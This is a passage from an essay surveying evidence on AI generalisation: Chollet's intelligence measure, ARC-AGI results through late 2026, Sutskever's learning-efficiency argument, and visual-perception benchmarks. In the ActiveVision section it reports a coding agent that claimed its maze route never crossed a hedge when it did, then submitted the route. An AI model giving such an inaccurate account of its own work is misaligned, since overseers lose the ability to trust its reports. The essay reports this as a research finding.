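He defines intelligence instead as the efficiency with which a system turns what it knows and experiences into new skills. Leaving out an average over possible courses of training, each task contributes

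value × skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

and a system's intelligence is the average of this over a chosen range of tasks. All the quantities below are relative to the length of the shortest program that does the task well enough:

- generalisation difficulty is the share of that program still missing if one has both the untrained system and the shortest program that performs perfectly in training;
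- priors are the share already present in the system before training;
- experience is the relevant information in the training that was new to the system. Information that the system failed to absorb counts again when somebody repeats it.

Suppose two people learn the same card game, starting with the same relevant knowledge, 0.2, and both reach a skill of 0.9. The generalisation difficulty is 0.4 and the value of the task is 1. The first person absorbs each lesson at once, so her experience is 0.3 and the formula gives 0.9 × 0.4 / (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.72. The second needs many repetitions, so his experience is 2.8 and the formula gives 0.9 × 0.4 / (0.2 + 2.8) = 0.12. By this measure, she is six times as intelligent at the game as he is, even though they play equally well.

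Nobody can calculate the formula for a real system, because it depends on the length of the shortest program, or Kolmogorov complexity, which cannot be computed. Chollet also has to choose the range of tasks. He chooses tasks that people can do, and acknowledges that this makes the measure human-centred.

The definition puts him somewhat at odds with the view that preferring simple solutions is enough. He imagines points on a line, where −0.75 is labelled "false" and 0.15 is labelled "true". The simplest rule is that positive numbers are true. But a third point, −0.1, is also true, so the rule gets it wrong. A learner who had kept the first two points and used the label of the nearer one would have been right. He argues that preparing for an uncertain future means keeping information that past cases did not require. The cow on the beach is a similar case.

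### A puzzle in words

Chollet's test, ARC-AGI, consists of puzzles that each have their own rule. The test taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Here is an invented example.

1. In the first pair, a black grid contains a blue square of nine cells, a green bar of three cells and a single red cell. The result contains only the square, which is now red.
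2. In the second pair, the shapes are a yellow L of five cells, a blue block of four and a pink bar of two. The result contains only the L, now pink.
3. The new grid contains an orange rectangle of twelve cells, a grey cross of five and a green bar of three.

After the first pair, the rule could be to keep the blue shape, to keep the square, or to paint something red. The second pair eliminates all of these. The natural rule that remains is to keep the largest shape and give it the colour of the smallest, so the answer is a green rectangle.

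Solving it takes no language or schooling. To put people and machines on a roughly equal footing, Chollet tries to restrict the puzzles to what psychologists call Core Knowledge, the assumptions about objects, goals, small numbers and geometry that people seem to be born with.

### From 3% to 96%

Scores on the first version, from 2019, stayed low for years. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), the winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the puzzles by brute force, trying out programs assembled from hand-written operations. Language models that relied on pretraining alone did badly, and the newest of them still did in March 2026. Two methods raised scores substantially in 2024. Competitors let a model train further on each puzzle's examples during the test, which brought the best score to 53.5%, and OpenAI's o1 and o3 models reasoned at length before answering.

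The second version, released in March 2025, combines several rules in one puzzle. People need about 300 seconds per puzzle, compared with 30 for the first version. In May 2025 Chollet and colleagues reported that o3 scored 3%. ARC Prize reported that by December the best commercial model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, had scored 37.6% and the winning competition entry 24%. In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%.

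Smaller systems improved almost as fast. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% in that year's competition, led by Yi-Chia Chen with 91.25%, and that all the winning programs can run without an internet connection. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one of the leading entries, built on a freely available language model. Several copies of the model independently write and test programs for a puzzle, and another stage inspects and revises their answers. The entry scored 87.22 on the public leaderboard, running on four modest graphics processors for twelve hours.

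### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 replaced the puzzles with small games in March 2026. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or what the goal is. Later levels build on what the player learned in earlier ones.

Scores depend on how many actions the AI takes. If a good human player finishes a level in h actions and the AI takes n, the AI scores (h/n)² for that level, up to a cap slightly above 1. An AI that takes twice as many actions as the human therefore scores 25%. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the first level carries 1/15 of the weight and the last carries 5/15.

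When the test came out, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. A model that finished only the first level of every game, using three times as many actions as a human, would have scored about 0.7%. The models therefore failed almost completely, though they may still have finished some levels. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that two newer models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, also scored below 1%.

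The often repeated claim that humans can solve 100% of the games is true of people as a group. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers considered it for the test only if at least two of them finished every level. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

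By autumn the picture had changed completely.

| Model | Standard setup | Setup adapted to the provider |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | 81.2% | not given |

The first row comes from ARC Prize and the others from Faisal. For Claude Fable 5.2, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had reported a slightly lower score of 79% in November. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) notes that users still complained about the failures of the model with the first perfect score.

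### What the adapted setup adds

A thirty-point difference between two setups raises the question of which score reflects the model's ability. OpenAI looked into this in July, when its GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8%. It found that the standard setup deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and the short notes it had written beside them, but it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the setup dropped the oldest part too.

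OpenAI changed two settings, keeping the reasoning from turn to turn and summarising old material instead of cutting it off. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games then rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model produced a sixth as much text. Neither setting contains any information about the games, and OpenAI uses both in its ordinary products.

Results were very different with programs that researchers had written specially for the games. One such program raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. A person had built knowledge of certain games into the program, and that knowledge did not carry over.

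The results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra also suggest that memory was the main obstacle. With little reasoning effort, the model scored 17.5% on the standard setup and 98.0% on the adapted one. With maximum effort, it scored 62.7% and 98.6%. The model could evidently learn the games, but it was poor at selecting which parts of its reasoning to save for later.

ARC Prize still defends the standard setup. The Decoder reports that the organisation wants to compare models without settings that favour one provider, and that it believes a future AGI should succeed under these conditions too. That is reasonable for ranking models, but the adapted setup seems fairer for judging whether they can learn something unfamiliar, since the human testers also kept their reasoning from one move to the next. ARC Prize now reports both results.

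Perhaps most surprisingly, GPT-6 Astra with the adapted setup needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize says it had expected people to keep their lead on this measure even if AI learned to finish the games. But the action count excludes thinking, which was expensive. The run averaged about $340 per game across the 55 games, while human testers received around $13 per attempt plus $5 for finishing. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) found that even among AI systems with similar accuracy, efficiency differed by a factor of more than a thousand.

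### Had the models practised?

The designers of ARC-AGI believe that AI models did well on its first two versions in something like the way a student can pass an exam by practising every type of question, without being good at anything new. They noticed that when Google's Gemini 3 was given a puzzle as a grid of bare numbers, its reasoning referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)". Those are the right colours, but nobody had told the model which number stood for which colour, or that the puzzle came from ARC-AGI.

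They also explain how a developer could go further, by having a model invent new puzzles in the same style, solve them, check its solutions automatically and train on the reasoning that worked. After millions of rounds, there may be few rules it hasn't practised. In Chollet's terms, the developer would then have turned a test of extreme generalisation into one of local generalisation, with whole puzzles in place of photographs.

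It is unclear how much of the rise this explains. For the third version, the designers made the private games harder than the 25 public ones and unlike them. They also checked whether one program could solve two games while being much shorter than two separate programs, which would mean the games were probably too similar. A developer could still train on invented games in the same general format, and outsiders can't inspect the training data of the leading models. Practice could therefore plausibly explain part of the results on version 3 too, but it would have to be practice at exploring unknown games in general, which is close to the ability that the critics say is missing.

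Some systems can solve ARC puzzles after training on very little data. ARC Prize describes one that trains only on the puzzle it is trying to solve and gets 20–34% of version 1 right. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small transformer from scratch in an hour and a half, using only about a thousand ARC puzzles. His model scored just 7% on version 2, and he argues that the benchmark remains unsolved when systems are judged by how much data they need. Chollet's formula gives his argument some support, because it puts priors in the denominator, and a model trained on much of the internet starts with enormous priors.

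*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the further doubt that a test built around one class of abstract puzzle may measure only aptitude for that class. ARC Prize says its results do not prove AGI, because its games have fixed rules and definite goals, which the real world often lacks. It plans to release a fourth version of its test, about inventing new ideas, in early 2027.

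These objections limit what the scores show about intelligence in general. They do little to support the prediction that systems based on large neural networks would keep failing at unfamiliar games, since the best score rose from 0.5% to 100% in eight months.

### Riddles with the numbers changed

Before these results, critics relied on another kind of test, which slightly changes a familiar problem. *Deep Learning with Python* gives a riddle in which Alice has N brothers and M sisters, and asks how many sisters one of her brothers has. The answer is M + 1, because Alice is his sister too. Chollet reports that language models usually answered correctly when the riddle used numbers common on the internet, and often failed when it used others.

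*GSM-Symbolic* (2024), by Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, did this systematically by turning school mathematics problems into templates and filling in new names and numbers. Accuracy fell when only the numbers changed, and fell much further, by up to 65%, when the researchers added an irrelevant remark. In one problem, somebody picks kiwis over three days, and five of them are smaller than average. Some models subtracted those five from the total.

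The Tower of Hanoi result that Marcus cited comes from a follow-up by Apple researchers, *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025). In a reply, Alex Lawsen pointed out that listing every move took the models close to their output limit, and that some of the study's river-crossing puzzles had no solution. When he asked instead for a program that prints the moves, models could handle 15 discs, which takes 32,767 moves. This suggests that the models had failed at writing out the steps rather than at finding the method, which is a different failure from being unable to generalise.

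All three tests revealed real faults in the models of their day, but they are weak evidence about models from late 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems. That doesn't directly show that the model would ignore the small kiwis. The model's play on ARC-AGI-3 is more relevant, because players do badly in those games if they rely on memorised answers or lose track of what they are doing. At frame 708 of one game, the model was still recording its position, the direction it faced and what it was carrying.

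### Proofs that nobody had written

Open problems in mathematics are a stricter test of novelty, because their proofs can't be in the training data. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which computer scientists had discussed for more than twenty years.

The conjecture is about puzzles like this one. Every house in a town needs a colour, and some pairs of houses have a rule that fixes the colour of one house once you choose the colour of the other. In some towns you can satisfy 99% of the rules, and in others at most 1%. According to the conjecture, once there are enough colours, telling these two kinds of town apart is NP-hard, which means at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody knows a fast method. To prove this, one has to translate a problem already known to be hard into such towns, and finding the translation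 is the creative part.

*The Mathocalypse* (Scott Aaronson, October 2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. Her judgement addresses the critics' natural reply that a model can combine known techniques without inventing any. It is one expert's description of one proof, but a model that only retrieved and blended what it had read should not have produced a completely new construction.

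A critic can still say that the proofs are little evidence of how quickly a model learns a subject it knows nothing about, because the models had already read a great deal of mathematics and practised it at length with automatic checks on their answers. In March 2026 the designers of ARC-AGI-3 argued that AI reasoning works only where a model has both broad knowledge and an exact way of checking answers, and they called it strange that reasoning should depend on knowledge.

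GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about networks, yet even with OpenAI's preferred settings it scored lower on simple games than OpenAI's estimate for the average person. In July this was good evidence for the critics. GPT-6 Astra's result in September weakened that evidence considerably, though outsiders can't tell whether the new model reasons more generally or has just been trained on more kinds of task.

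Faisal reports that the organisers of the ARC Prize think both the games and that year's proofs depend on finding goals, planning, remembering and exploring. They add that the proofs concerned problems somebody had already stated formally. A model that finds a new construction for a famous conjecture has done something original, but it didn't have to come up with the question.

### Two students

The best-known recent argument about generalisation is mostly about how quickly models learn, which is a separate matter from whether they can handle new kinds of task. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, made it in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (*Ilya Sutskever*). He said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and called this fundamental.

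He started from the puzzle that models did extremely well on hard tests while their economic impact lagged far behind. A user might point out a bug, and the model would apologise, fix it and introduce a second one. When the user complained about that, it would bring back the first.

To explain this, Sutskever imagines two students of competitive programming. The first practises for 10,000 hours, learns every technique and becomes one of the best. The second practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career, because she seems to have a talent that will carry over to other work. He thinks models are a more extreme version of the first student.

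Sutskever suspects that developers make this worse without meaning to. Pretraining uses all the data available, but developers have to choose the tasks for reinforcement learning. They want good test results on release day, so they take inspiration from the tests when choosing tasks. If models also generalise poorly, their scores will rise faster than their usefulness. This explanation fits what the designers of ARC-AGI found in Gemini's reasoning, although Sutskever presents it as a guess.

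Patel says that models need far more examples than people and, separately, that they are harder to teach. A researcher can train a junior colleague by showing her code and talking through ideas, without inventing a score for every step. Sutskever thinks people are easier to teach because they have a reliable inner sense of how well they are doing. A teenager notices at once that she is driving badly, and after about ten hours of practice she can drive. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, by contrast, a model learns nothing from a long attempt until the attempt is over and somebody grades it.

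Sutskever still says of human-like learning, "I think it can be done", and takes the existence of people as proof. His one reservation is that human neurons may do more computing than we think, which would make such learning harder to achieve. He has founded a company on the expectation that a better method exists. So one can accept his view of premise 1 entirely and still reject the conclusion that capability must level off.

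### Did evolution do the training?

Sutskever accepts that people may owe their talent for seeing and moving to hundreds of millions of years of evolution. He recalls that at five he could probably recognise cars well enough to drive, though he had spent most of his life at home. But none of our distant ancestors wrote code or proved theorems. If people learn these things quickly and reliably too, he argues, they must have a better way of learning, not just a head start from evolution.

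This is less conclusive than it sounds. Mathematics may rely on abilities that evolved long ago, such as the sense of number and space described in Core Knowledge, and people designed its notation, like that of programming languages, to suit human minds. Evolution could also have produced the better way of learning. In that case, it would be fair to compare pretraining with evolution plus childhood, and most of the human advantage would disappear. A model meeting a new game would correspond to an adult meeting one, and there GPT-6 Astra needed about half as many actions as people did.

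Chollet answers part of this. He describes evolution as a very slow channel that can pass on only what affects survival and stays the same for many generations. The size of the human genome supports him. Its roughly three billion letters, at two bits each, come to 750 megabytes. A model with a trillion parameters can take up two terabytes, over two thousand times as much. So what evolution gave us must be compact, such as a few basic assumptions and a good method of learning, rather than a large store of knowledge.

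The objection therefore refutes the claim that people learn efficiently from a blank start, but it doesn't mean the human advantage is permanent. If the useful part of the genome fits into less than 750 megabytes, engineers might discover it themselves or get a training process to do so. But the genome's size isn't a measure of how hard the search would be, and evolution needed an enormous number of organisms and a very long time.

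### Thirty million words

The gap in data is easiest to measure for language. Wilkins (2026), in *Even Babies Are Still Way Better at Learning Than AI Models*, quotes Michael Frank, a cognitive scientist at Stanford, who says that toddlers begin to form surprisingly good sentences after hearing 10 to 30 million words. Frank says that if you train GPT-2, a model from 2019, on 30 million words, "you get a nonsense generator". Meta trained Llama 3, a model from 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens, which is several hundred thousand times as many words as a toddler hears.

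The ratio overstates the difference in some ways. A toddler also sees, touches and gets answers from the people around her. And Llama 3 learned many languages, programming and a large part of an encyclopedia, which no toddler knows. Sutskever concedes this too, but adds that a fifteen-year-old has a deeper knowledge of the things she does know.

GPT-2 is also an old design. In the BabyLM Challenge, researchers compete to train the best language model on no more than 100 million words. The organisers reported in 2023 that the winning entries did better on the competition's tests than models trained on trillions of words. Those tests covered grammar and basic understanding, not the full range of what a modern chatbot can do. BabyVLM-V2 (2025) describes a compact model trained from scratch on video and speech recorded from an infant's surroundings. The model beat OpenAI's GPT-4o at some tasks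 adapted from a test for small children.

Part of the gap reflects how developers choose to train models. As long as more text is available, a company has little reason to find out how much a model can learn from 30 million words. The rest of the gap is probably real, and it matters most where few examples exist, such as for a rare disease or one firm's way of working.

### Learning after deployment

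A new employee knows little about the firm on her first day, but Patel estimates that she is well worth her salary after six months. A language model normally can't improve in this way, because its weights stay the same after its release. Training that continues during use, which researchers call continual learning, would change this.

Sutskever thinks the term AGI has misled people, because it suggests a finished mind that can already do every job. By that standard, a human isn't an AGI. He would rather build something like a brilliant, eager fifteen-year-old who knows little but can learn to be a programmer or a doctor. Copies of this system could learn different jobs at the same time and then pool what they had learned, which people cannot do. Patel points out that the combined system might in effect become superintelligent even if it never improved its own design.

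Two substitutes already exist. The first is keeping notes. Frieder's system for ARC-AGI-3 saves the rules it has confirmed, the guesses it has ruled out and any useful scripts in files that remain when the model's working memory is full. It scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard, and no one trained its weights on the test games. The second is training the model briefly on the task at hand, as the 2024 competitors did.

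Notes work well for rules that people can put into words. They are less suited to skills that are hard to describe, such as how a surgeon handles tissue or how an editor hears that a sentence is wrong, and a model has to find and reread them each time. Changing the weights could store such skills, but it poses serious engineering problems, because new training can damage old abilities and a company would have to check a product that changes every week.

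### Larger networks, trained differently

In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, the independent writer Gwern (2024) asks why neural networks are "smart in such stupid ways" while brains are stupid in smart ways. He suggests, more radically, that the two are on opposite sides of the bias-variance trade-off. Language models keep variance low by training on vast amounts of data, while brains, on this view, keep bias low by having far more connections than their experience would seem to require.

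Developers could imitate the brain by training an extremely large network on a small, varied and carefully filtered dataset. They would use very large step sizes, which knock the network out of solutions that merely memorise the data and might "catapult" it to one that generalises as people do. The idea builds on double descent and on grokking, in which a small transformer found the rule behind its examples long after it had memorised them. Gwern thinks such a network would need much less data and would resist adversarial examples but, like most people, would remember few facts.

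If the proposal is right, premise 3 fails, because networks would need more parameters, less data and a different training method. Gwern rates the proposal "unlikely" to be correct and suggests testing it by training models with several trillion parameters for relatively few steps, then trying them on arithmetic and small pictures. Gwern expects such a network to perform badly until close to the end of training.

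## How deeply models perceive

A high score on ARC-AGI reveals little about how well a model sees, because a program can convert the test's grids of coloured cells into numbers without losing any information. Part of Premise 1 is that AI systems perceive shallowly. In 2026 several teams tested this with pictures that most people find easy, and the leading models did very badly on some of them.

### How a picture becomes tokens

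Companies publish little about how their leading models process pictures. Openly available models, however, mostly use four steps to process a picture, such as a square one 1,024 pixels wide.

1. Software cuts the picture into patches of, say, 16 by 16 pixels, which gives 64 × 64 = 4,096 patches.
2. A network called an encoder turns each patch into a vector, which is a list of numbers. The patches exchange information in each of the encoder's layers, so the vector for a patch of fur may come to show that the fur belongs to a cat's ear.
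3. Many models merge each block of four neighbouring patches, leaving 1,024 vectors, and convert these into the format that the language model uses for words.
4. The language model receives this row of picture tokens together with the user's question. It usually writes out some reasoning before it answers.

The encoder usually processes an image without access to the question, so it produces the same tokens whether the user wants to know the colour of the sky or the number of birds in it. *An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) points out that the model can still look again, in a sense, by shifting its attention from some picture tokens to others as it writes. Only tests can show whether models do this well.

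### Losing a rope

Suppose a model is given a photograph of tangled ropes and must find where the rope that starts at the letter S ends. It can lose track of the rope at several points.

The first is before the encoder starts. If the software shrinks the photograph from 4,096 pixels wide to 1,024, a four-pixel gap between two strands becomes one pixel, and the strands may merge.

Splitting an image into patches cuts a rope in it into pieces. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) suspect in *KidVis* that this is why models are so bad at following lines. The network has to connect the piece that leaves one patch at its right edge with the piece that enters the next. Where two ropes cross, it also has to record which of the four ends belong together.

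The encoder may discard this information even though the vector has room for it. Four merged patches contain 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 colour values, or 24,576 bits at 8 bits each, while a vector of 4,096 16-bit numbers has 65,536 bits. Training determines what the vector keeps. CLIP, for example, was trained to match pictures with captions. Such training does little to make an encoder preserve the exact course of a rope, because captions hardly ever mention it.

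Finally, the model may lose track of the rope while reasoning. If it writes that the rope "curves down to the left" and two ropes do that, its next step may follow the wrong one. *Baby Vision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives a real case in which winding lines lead from a plastic cup, an old newspaper and an apple core to three coloured bins. Google's Gemini 3 Pro described the cup's line in confident detail, as the outermost path on the left, but switched lines at a crossing and sent the cup and the apple core to each other's bins.

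### Why people look again

People can't take in the tangle at a glance either. Human sight is sharp only near the centre of the gaze, so people look at one stretch of rope, guess where it goes, look there, and go back if they guessed wrong. Where people look also depends on what they want to find out. In a classic experiment that Zhang and colleagues cite, viewers' eyes took different routes over the same painting depending on what they had been asked about it.

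This method is not foolproof. In chest X-rays, readers never looked directly at about 30% of the nodules they missed. But a person who missed something can look at the scene again, whereas a model that answers from one encoding can return only to its tokens. If the encoder dropped the gap between two strands, the model can't recover it by reasoning. Software that lets the model crop and enlarge part of the picture removes this restriction, because the encoder then processes a new picture.

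### Puzzles for small children

In January 2026, Chen and colleagues published BabyVision, a set of 388 puzzles that need little language or knowledge. They based the puzzles on textbooks for children under 12 and tests of visual development. The tasks include finding the shadow that matches a figure, counting the blocks in a stack and following a line through a maze. Sixteen adults averaged 94.1%. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 49.7%, followed by GPT-5.2 with 34.4%. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 14.2%.

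Children took a short version with 20 puzzles. Most models did worse than the average three-year-old, and Gemini 3 Pro was about 20 percentage points, or four puzzles, behind the six-year-olds. The children all came from one school, so these comparisons are rough.

Chen and colleagues sort the mistakes into four kinds:

- Loss of fine detail. A person checks whether a missing piece fits by comparing outlines. Gemini described each piece in words, such as one with a "shoulder", and chose the wrong one.
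- Loss of identity. The model starts on one line and ends on another, as with the bins.
- Failure of spatial imagination. Asked how a stack of blocks looks from the side, the model works out column heights in words and forgets which blocks hide others.
- Failure to find the visual rule. The model keeps track of colours when the pattern depends on how the shapes change.

They trace all four to what they call the verbalization bottleneck. On this account, models translate a picture into language before reasoning about it, and lose whatever language can't express. For example, the translation can preserve "a red car on a road" but not the exact curve of a boundary.

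The account fits many of the mistakes, but two of the paper's own results suggest it isn't the whole explanation. If language were the main obstacle, image generators should do well at tracing, because they can answer by drawing on the picture instead of describing it. But on a version of the test adapted for drawing, the best generator scored 18.3% overall, and all three generators scored 0% on mazes and on connecting lines. Models that answer in words can also follow at least some curves. On puzzles about following curves through intersections, Gemini 3 Pro got 83.3% right, while Claude Opus 4.5 and several other models got none.

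Chen and colleagues also tried to correct the weakness by giving a small open model from Alibaba's Qwen family, with 8 billion parameters, reinforcement learning on 1,400 similar puzzles. Its BabyVision score rose from 13.1% to 17.9%. On one kind of pattern completion, its score rose from 23.3% to 45%, but on visual tracking it fell from 10.8% to 9.6%. They think this training mostly teaches a model to reason at greater length, which helps little with following a line.

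*KidVis* found a smaller gap with easier questions. Three children aged six and seven averaged 95.32 out of 100, while GPT-5 scored 67.33. Tracking was again GPT-5's weakest ability, at 48, and visual memory was its strongest, at 82. Models also tended to answer from prior knowledge instead of the picture, for example by saying that a cat drawn with five legs had four.

Wang and colleagues describe a "Scaling Law Paradox" in which larger open models were often no better than smaller ones in the same family. For example, Qwen's model with 8 billion parameters scored 38.58, while the one with 30 billion scored 36.27. This result is less surprising given that the larger model uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for any one token, so it takes more storage than the smaller model but no more computation.

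### The same puzzles with Python

Later scores on BabyVision are much higher, but most of the improvement comes from a change in the test setup. Kimi published results for several models with and without access to the programming language Python when it released its open model K2.6. With Python, a model can cut out and enlarge part of a picture, measure distances or compute which areas of one colour are connected.

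| Model | Without Python | With Python |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 49.7% | 80.2% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 39.8% | 68.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.6% | 68.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 36.5% | 40.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.8% | 38.4% |

K2.6 scored 68.5% with tools, so its result isn't directly comparable with the original best score of 49.7%, which a model achieved without them. Without Python, K2.6 did worse than Gemini 3 Pro. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro improved on its predecessor by only about two points, and Claude Opus 4.6 by less than one. OpenAI's models improved more, from 34.4% for GPT-5.2 to 49.7% for GPT-5.4, though the two scores come from different testers.

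Tools alone don't explain the second column either. Python raised the older Kimi K2.5's score by 4 points and K2.6's by almost 29, so the model must have become much better at using Python between the two versions. These results call for some caution because Moonshot AI, the company behind Kimi, ran the Python tests of its competitors itself, and several of BabyVision's creators work there. But GPT-5.4 did better than either Kimi model, so familiarity with the puzzles is unlikely to be the main reason for high scores.

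### Seventeen tasks that need a second look

ActiveVision, which Zhang and colleagues released in July 2026, consists of pictures that nobody can sum up in a sentence. A program first draws random shapes and curves, so the correct answer is known. An image generator then makes the drawing look like a photograph. For instance, tangled loops become ropes on driftwood, and a chain of arrows becomes stones linked by footprints.

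The 85 pictures cover 17 tasks, with five pictures each. Some tasks involve counting things scattered across the picture, others following a path, and the rest comparing fine details in distant places. Three people averaged 96.1% and needed about half a minute per picture. The best model, GPT-5.5, got nine pictures right (10.6%), and Claude Fable 5 got three right (3.5%). With so few pictures, the order of the models means little, but the gap between the models and people is far too large to be chance.

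Going from no reasoning to the maximum raised GPT-5.5's score only from 2.4% to 10.6%, while its cost rose almost a hundredfold. It also scored 2.4% when given the questions without the pictures, so the pictures made no measurable difference until it reasoned.

The models' errors went beyond the occasional slips that strict scoring punishes. In three tasks, the model had to list every point along a path in the right order, and one slip made the whole answer wrong. A model that got 90% of steps right would still complete a six-step path 53% of the time, but no model completed a path in 18 runs, and they mostly lost the path after the first or second step. When counting, they left out a larger share the more there was to count. When comparing two panels, they tended to answer that nothing differed, and in some runs they missed every real difference.

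Zhang and colleagues also let three coding agents write their own programs to analyse the pictures. Claude Fable 5 then solved 50.6%, GPT-5.5 37.6% and Claude Opus 4.8 24.7%. The agents did best at comparing details, where a program can cut out a shape and measure it. Following a path remained hard. GPT-5.5 solved one of the 25 path-following pictures and Fable 5 solved ten, and none of the agents solved any of the tangled loops. The agents took 12 to 15 minutes and cost $2.74 to $7.63 per picture.

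A program can do much of the looking for a model, but the model still has to see well enough to notice when the program is wrong. In one maze, an agent used a program that mistook a shadowed hedge for a corridor and drew a route through it. The agent looked at the drawing, said that the route never crossed a hedge, and submitted it, though a person would have noticed the error at once.

Part of the difficulty is knowing where to look. *3DHarnessBench (2026)* tests whether models can write code that reproduces a three-dimensional object. Gemini 3.1 Pro did much worse when it had to choose its own views of the object than when it got a ready-made set. In a trial with ten objects, it used views chosen by Claude Fable 5 instead, and on most measures it matched or nearly matched its performance with the ready-made set.

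### What was still hard in November

*HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026), the most recent of these tests, includes a newer generation of models. Su, Lin and colleagues collected 2,876 questions on tasks ranging from reading labels to recognising mirror images. They kept a question only if three people independently gave the same correct answer and nobody could answer it without the picture. GPT-6 Astra scored highest, with 65.6%.

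The test's design lowers this score in one way and raises it in another. Su and colleagues removed questions that models already answered reliably, so the score measures performance on the harder questions that remained, not average visual ability. But a model gets credit for a question if any of three attempts is right. If all the questions were equally hard and the attempts independent, a model that is right 30% of the time would score 1 − 0.7³ = 65.7%. The real single-attempt accuracy is probably above 30%, because questions differ in difficulty, but it could be well below 65.6%.

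Less selective tests give a better idea of ordinary use. Roboflow, which sells computer vision software, reports in *Claude Fable 5 for Vision* (2026) that Fable 5 passed 14 of 14 tasks on understanding objects, 15 of 19 on spatial relations and 7 of 9 on documents, but only 3 of 10 on counting. The same model solved 3.5% of ActiveVision, so a model can be very useful for looking at pictures and still fail almost all visual tasks of certain kinds.

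Models also did worst at counting on HumanSightBench. The best counting score, even with three attempts, was GPT-6 Astra's 27.5%. In one picture, 106 rings have exactly the same colour as a marked one. Four leading models gave totals between 16 and 171, and each changed its answer from one attempt to the next. This task is tedious for people too, and they were allowed to zoom in. In another picture, a speech bubble contains the misspelled word "cirto". The same four models read it as the intended word, "grito" (Spanish for "shout"), in all twelve attempts.

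On line tracing, however, GPT-6 Astra got 84% of the questions right, up from 28% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the model from July. The scores imply only about 25 such questions. The comparison may also exaggerate the improvement, because if Su and colleagues used the older model to filter out easy questions, they removed some that it had answered correctly. Even so, a rise from 7 correct answers to 21 is hard to dismiss, and earlier tests had found line tracing to be the models' weakest ability.

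Su and colleagues warn that a wrong answer doesn't prove the model failed to see something. The model may have misunderstood the question or reasoned badly about what it saw. The misspelled word could be such a case, since a model may well see the letters and then "correct" them.

### Elephant skin and clock hands

Other classifiers have made errors like mistaking a leopard-print sofa for a leopard. In 2018 Robert Geirhos and his colleagues made pictures that combined the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. People nearly always went by the shape and said "cat". When a standard network trained on ImageNet chose either the shape or the texture, it chose the shape only 22% of the time. The team then trained the same kind of network on pictures whose textures they had replaced at random, so that texture no longer predicted the label, and it chose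 the shape 81% of the time.

The network's design stayed the same in this experiment, so its apparent inability to perceive shape was mostly a bias learned from the training pictures.

Much newer models still show traces of that preference. Wang and colleagues found that models assembling a jigsaw match colours and patterns but neglect the outlines of the pieces. In one picture from Su and colleagues, a panda is hidden in zigzag stripes. GPT-6 Astra answered "cat" twice and "tiger" once, apparently because it relied on the stripes and the ear shape instead of the whole outline.

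Clocks with hands test a different kind of precision. At 6:35 the minute hand points exactly at the 7, and the hour hand is only 12.5 degrees behind it. *KidVis* includes a clock task, and Wang and colleagues observed that models rely on rough descriptions such as "pointing near 7". That description fits both hands here, so a model that reasons from it may well answer 7:35. To get the time right, the model has to tell the hands apart by length and width, measure their angles, and notice that at 7:35 the hour hand would be more than halfway from the 7 to the 8. It can't do this if the angles were lost before it began reasoning, even if it knows how clocks work.

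### Seeing in order to act

Robots can help check the results of tests that use still pictures, because a robot gets a new view after every movement and can correct an early mistake. It can start reaching for a cup without the cup's exact position, as long as it detects on the way that its hand is too far to the left.

General-purpose models can already do some of this. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, had language models control a simulated humanoid robot in ten tasks. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. The same month, Google DeepMind announced Gemini Robotics 2.5, a model made for robots. In a trial on Mercedes-Benz production lines, a humanoid running Google DeepMind's robot models picked and packed car parts with 96% success.

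Both results are hard to reconcile with the idea that AI perceives too shallowly to act in the world at all. They are weaker evidence of how deep its perception is, since neither test requires anything like following one rope through a tangle. A production line presents the same parts in similar positions all day, so the robot mostly handles familiar cases, and one failure in 25 would still be a nuisance there. The 39 failed attempts in the simulation could be due to poor planning or clumsy movement as much as to poor sight.

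### Design, training or test setup

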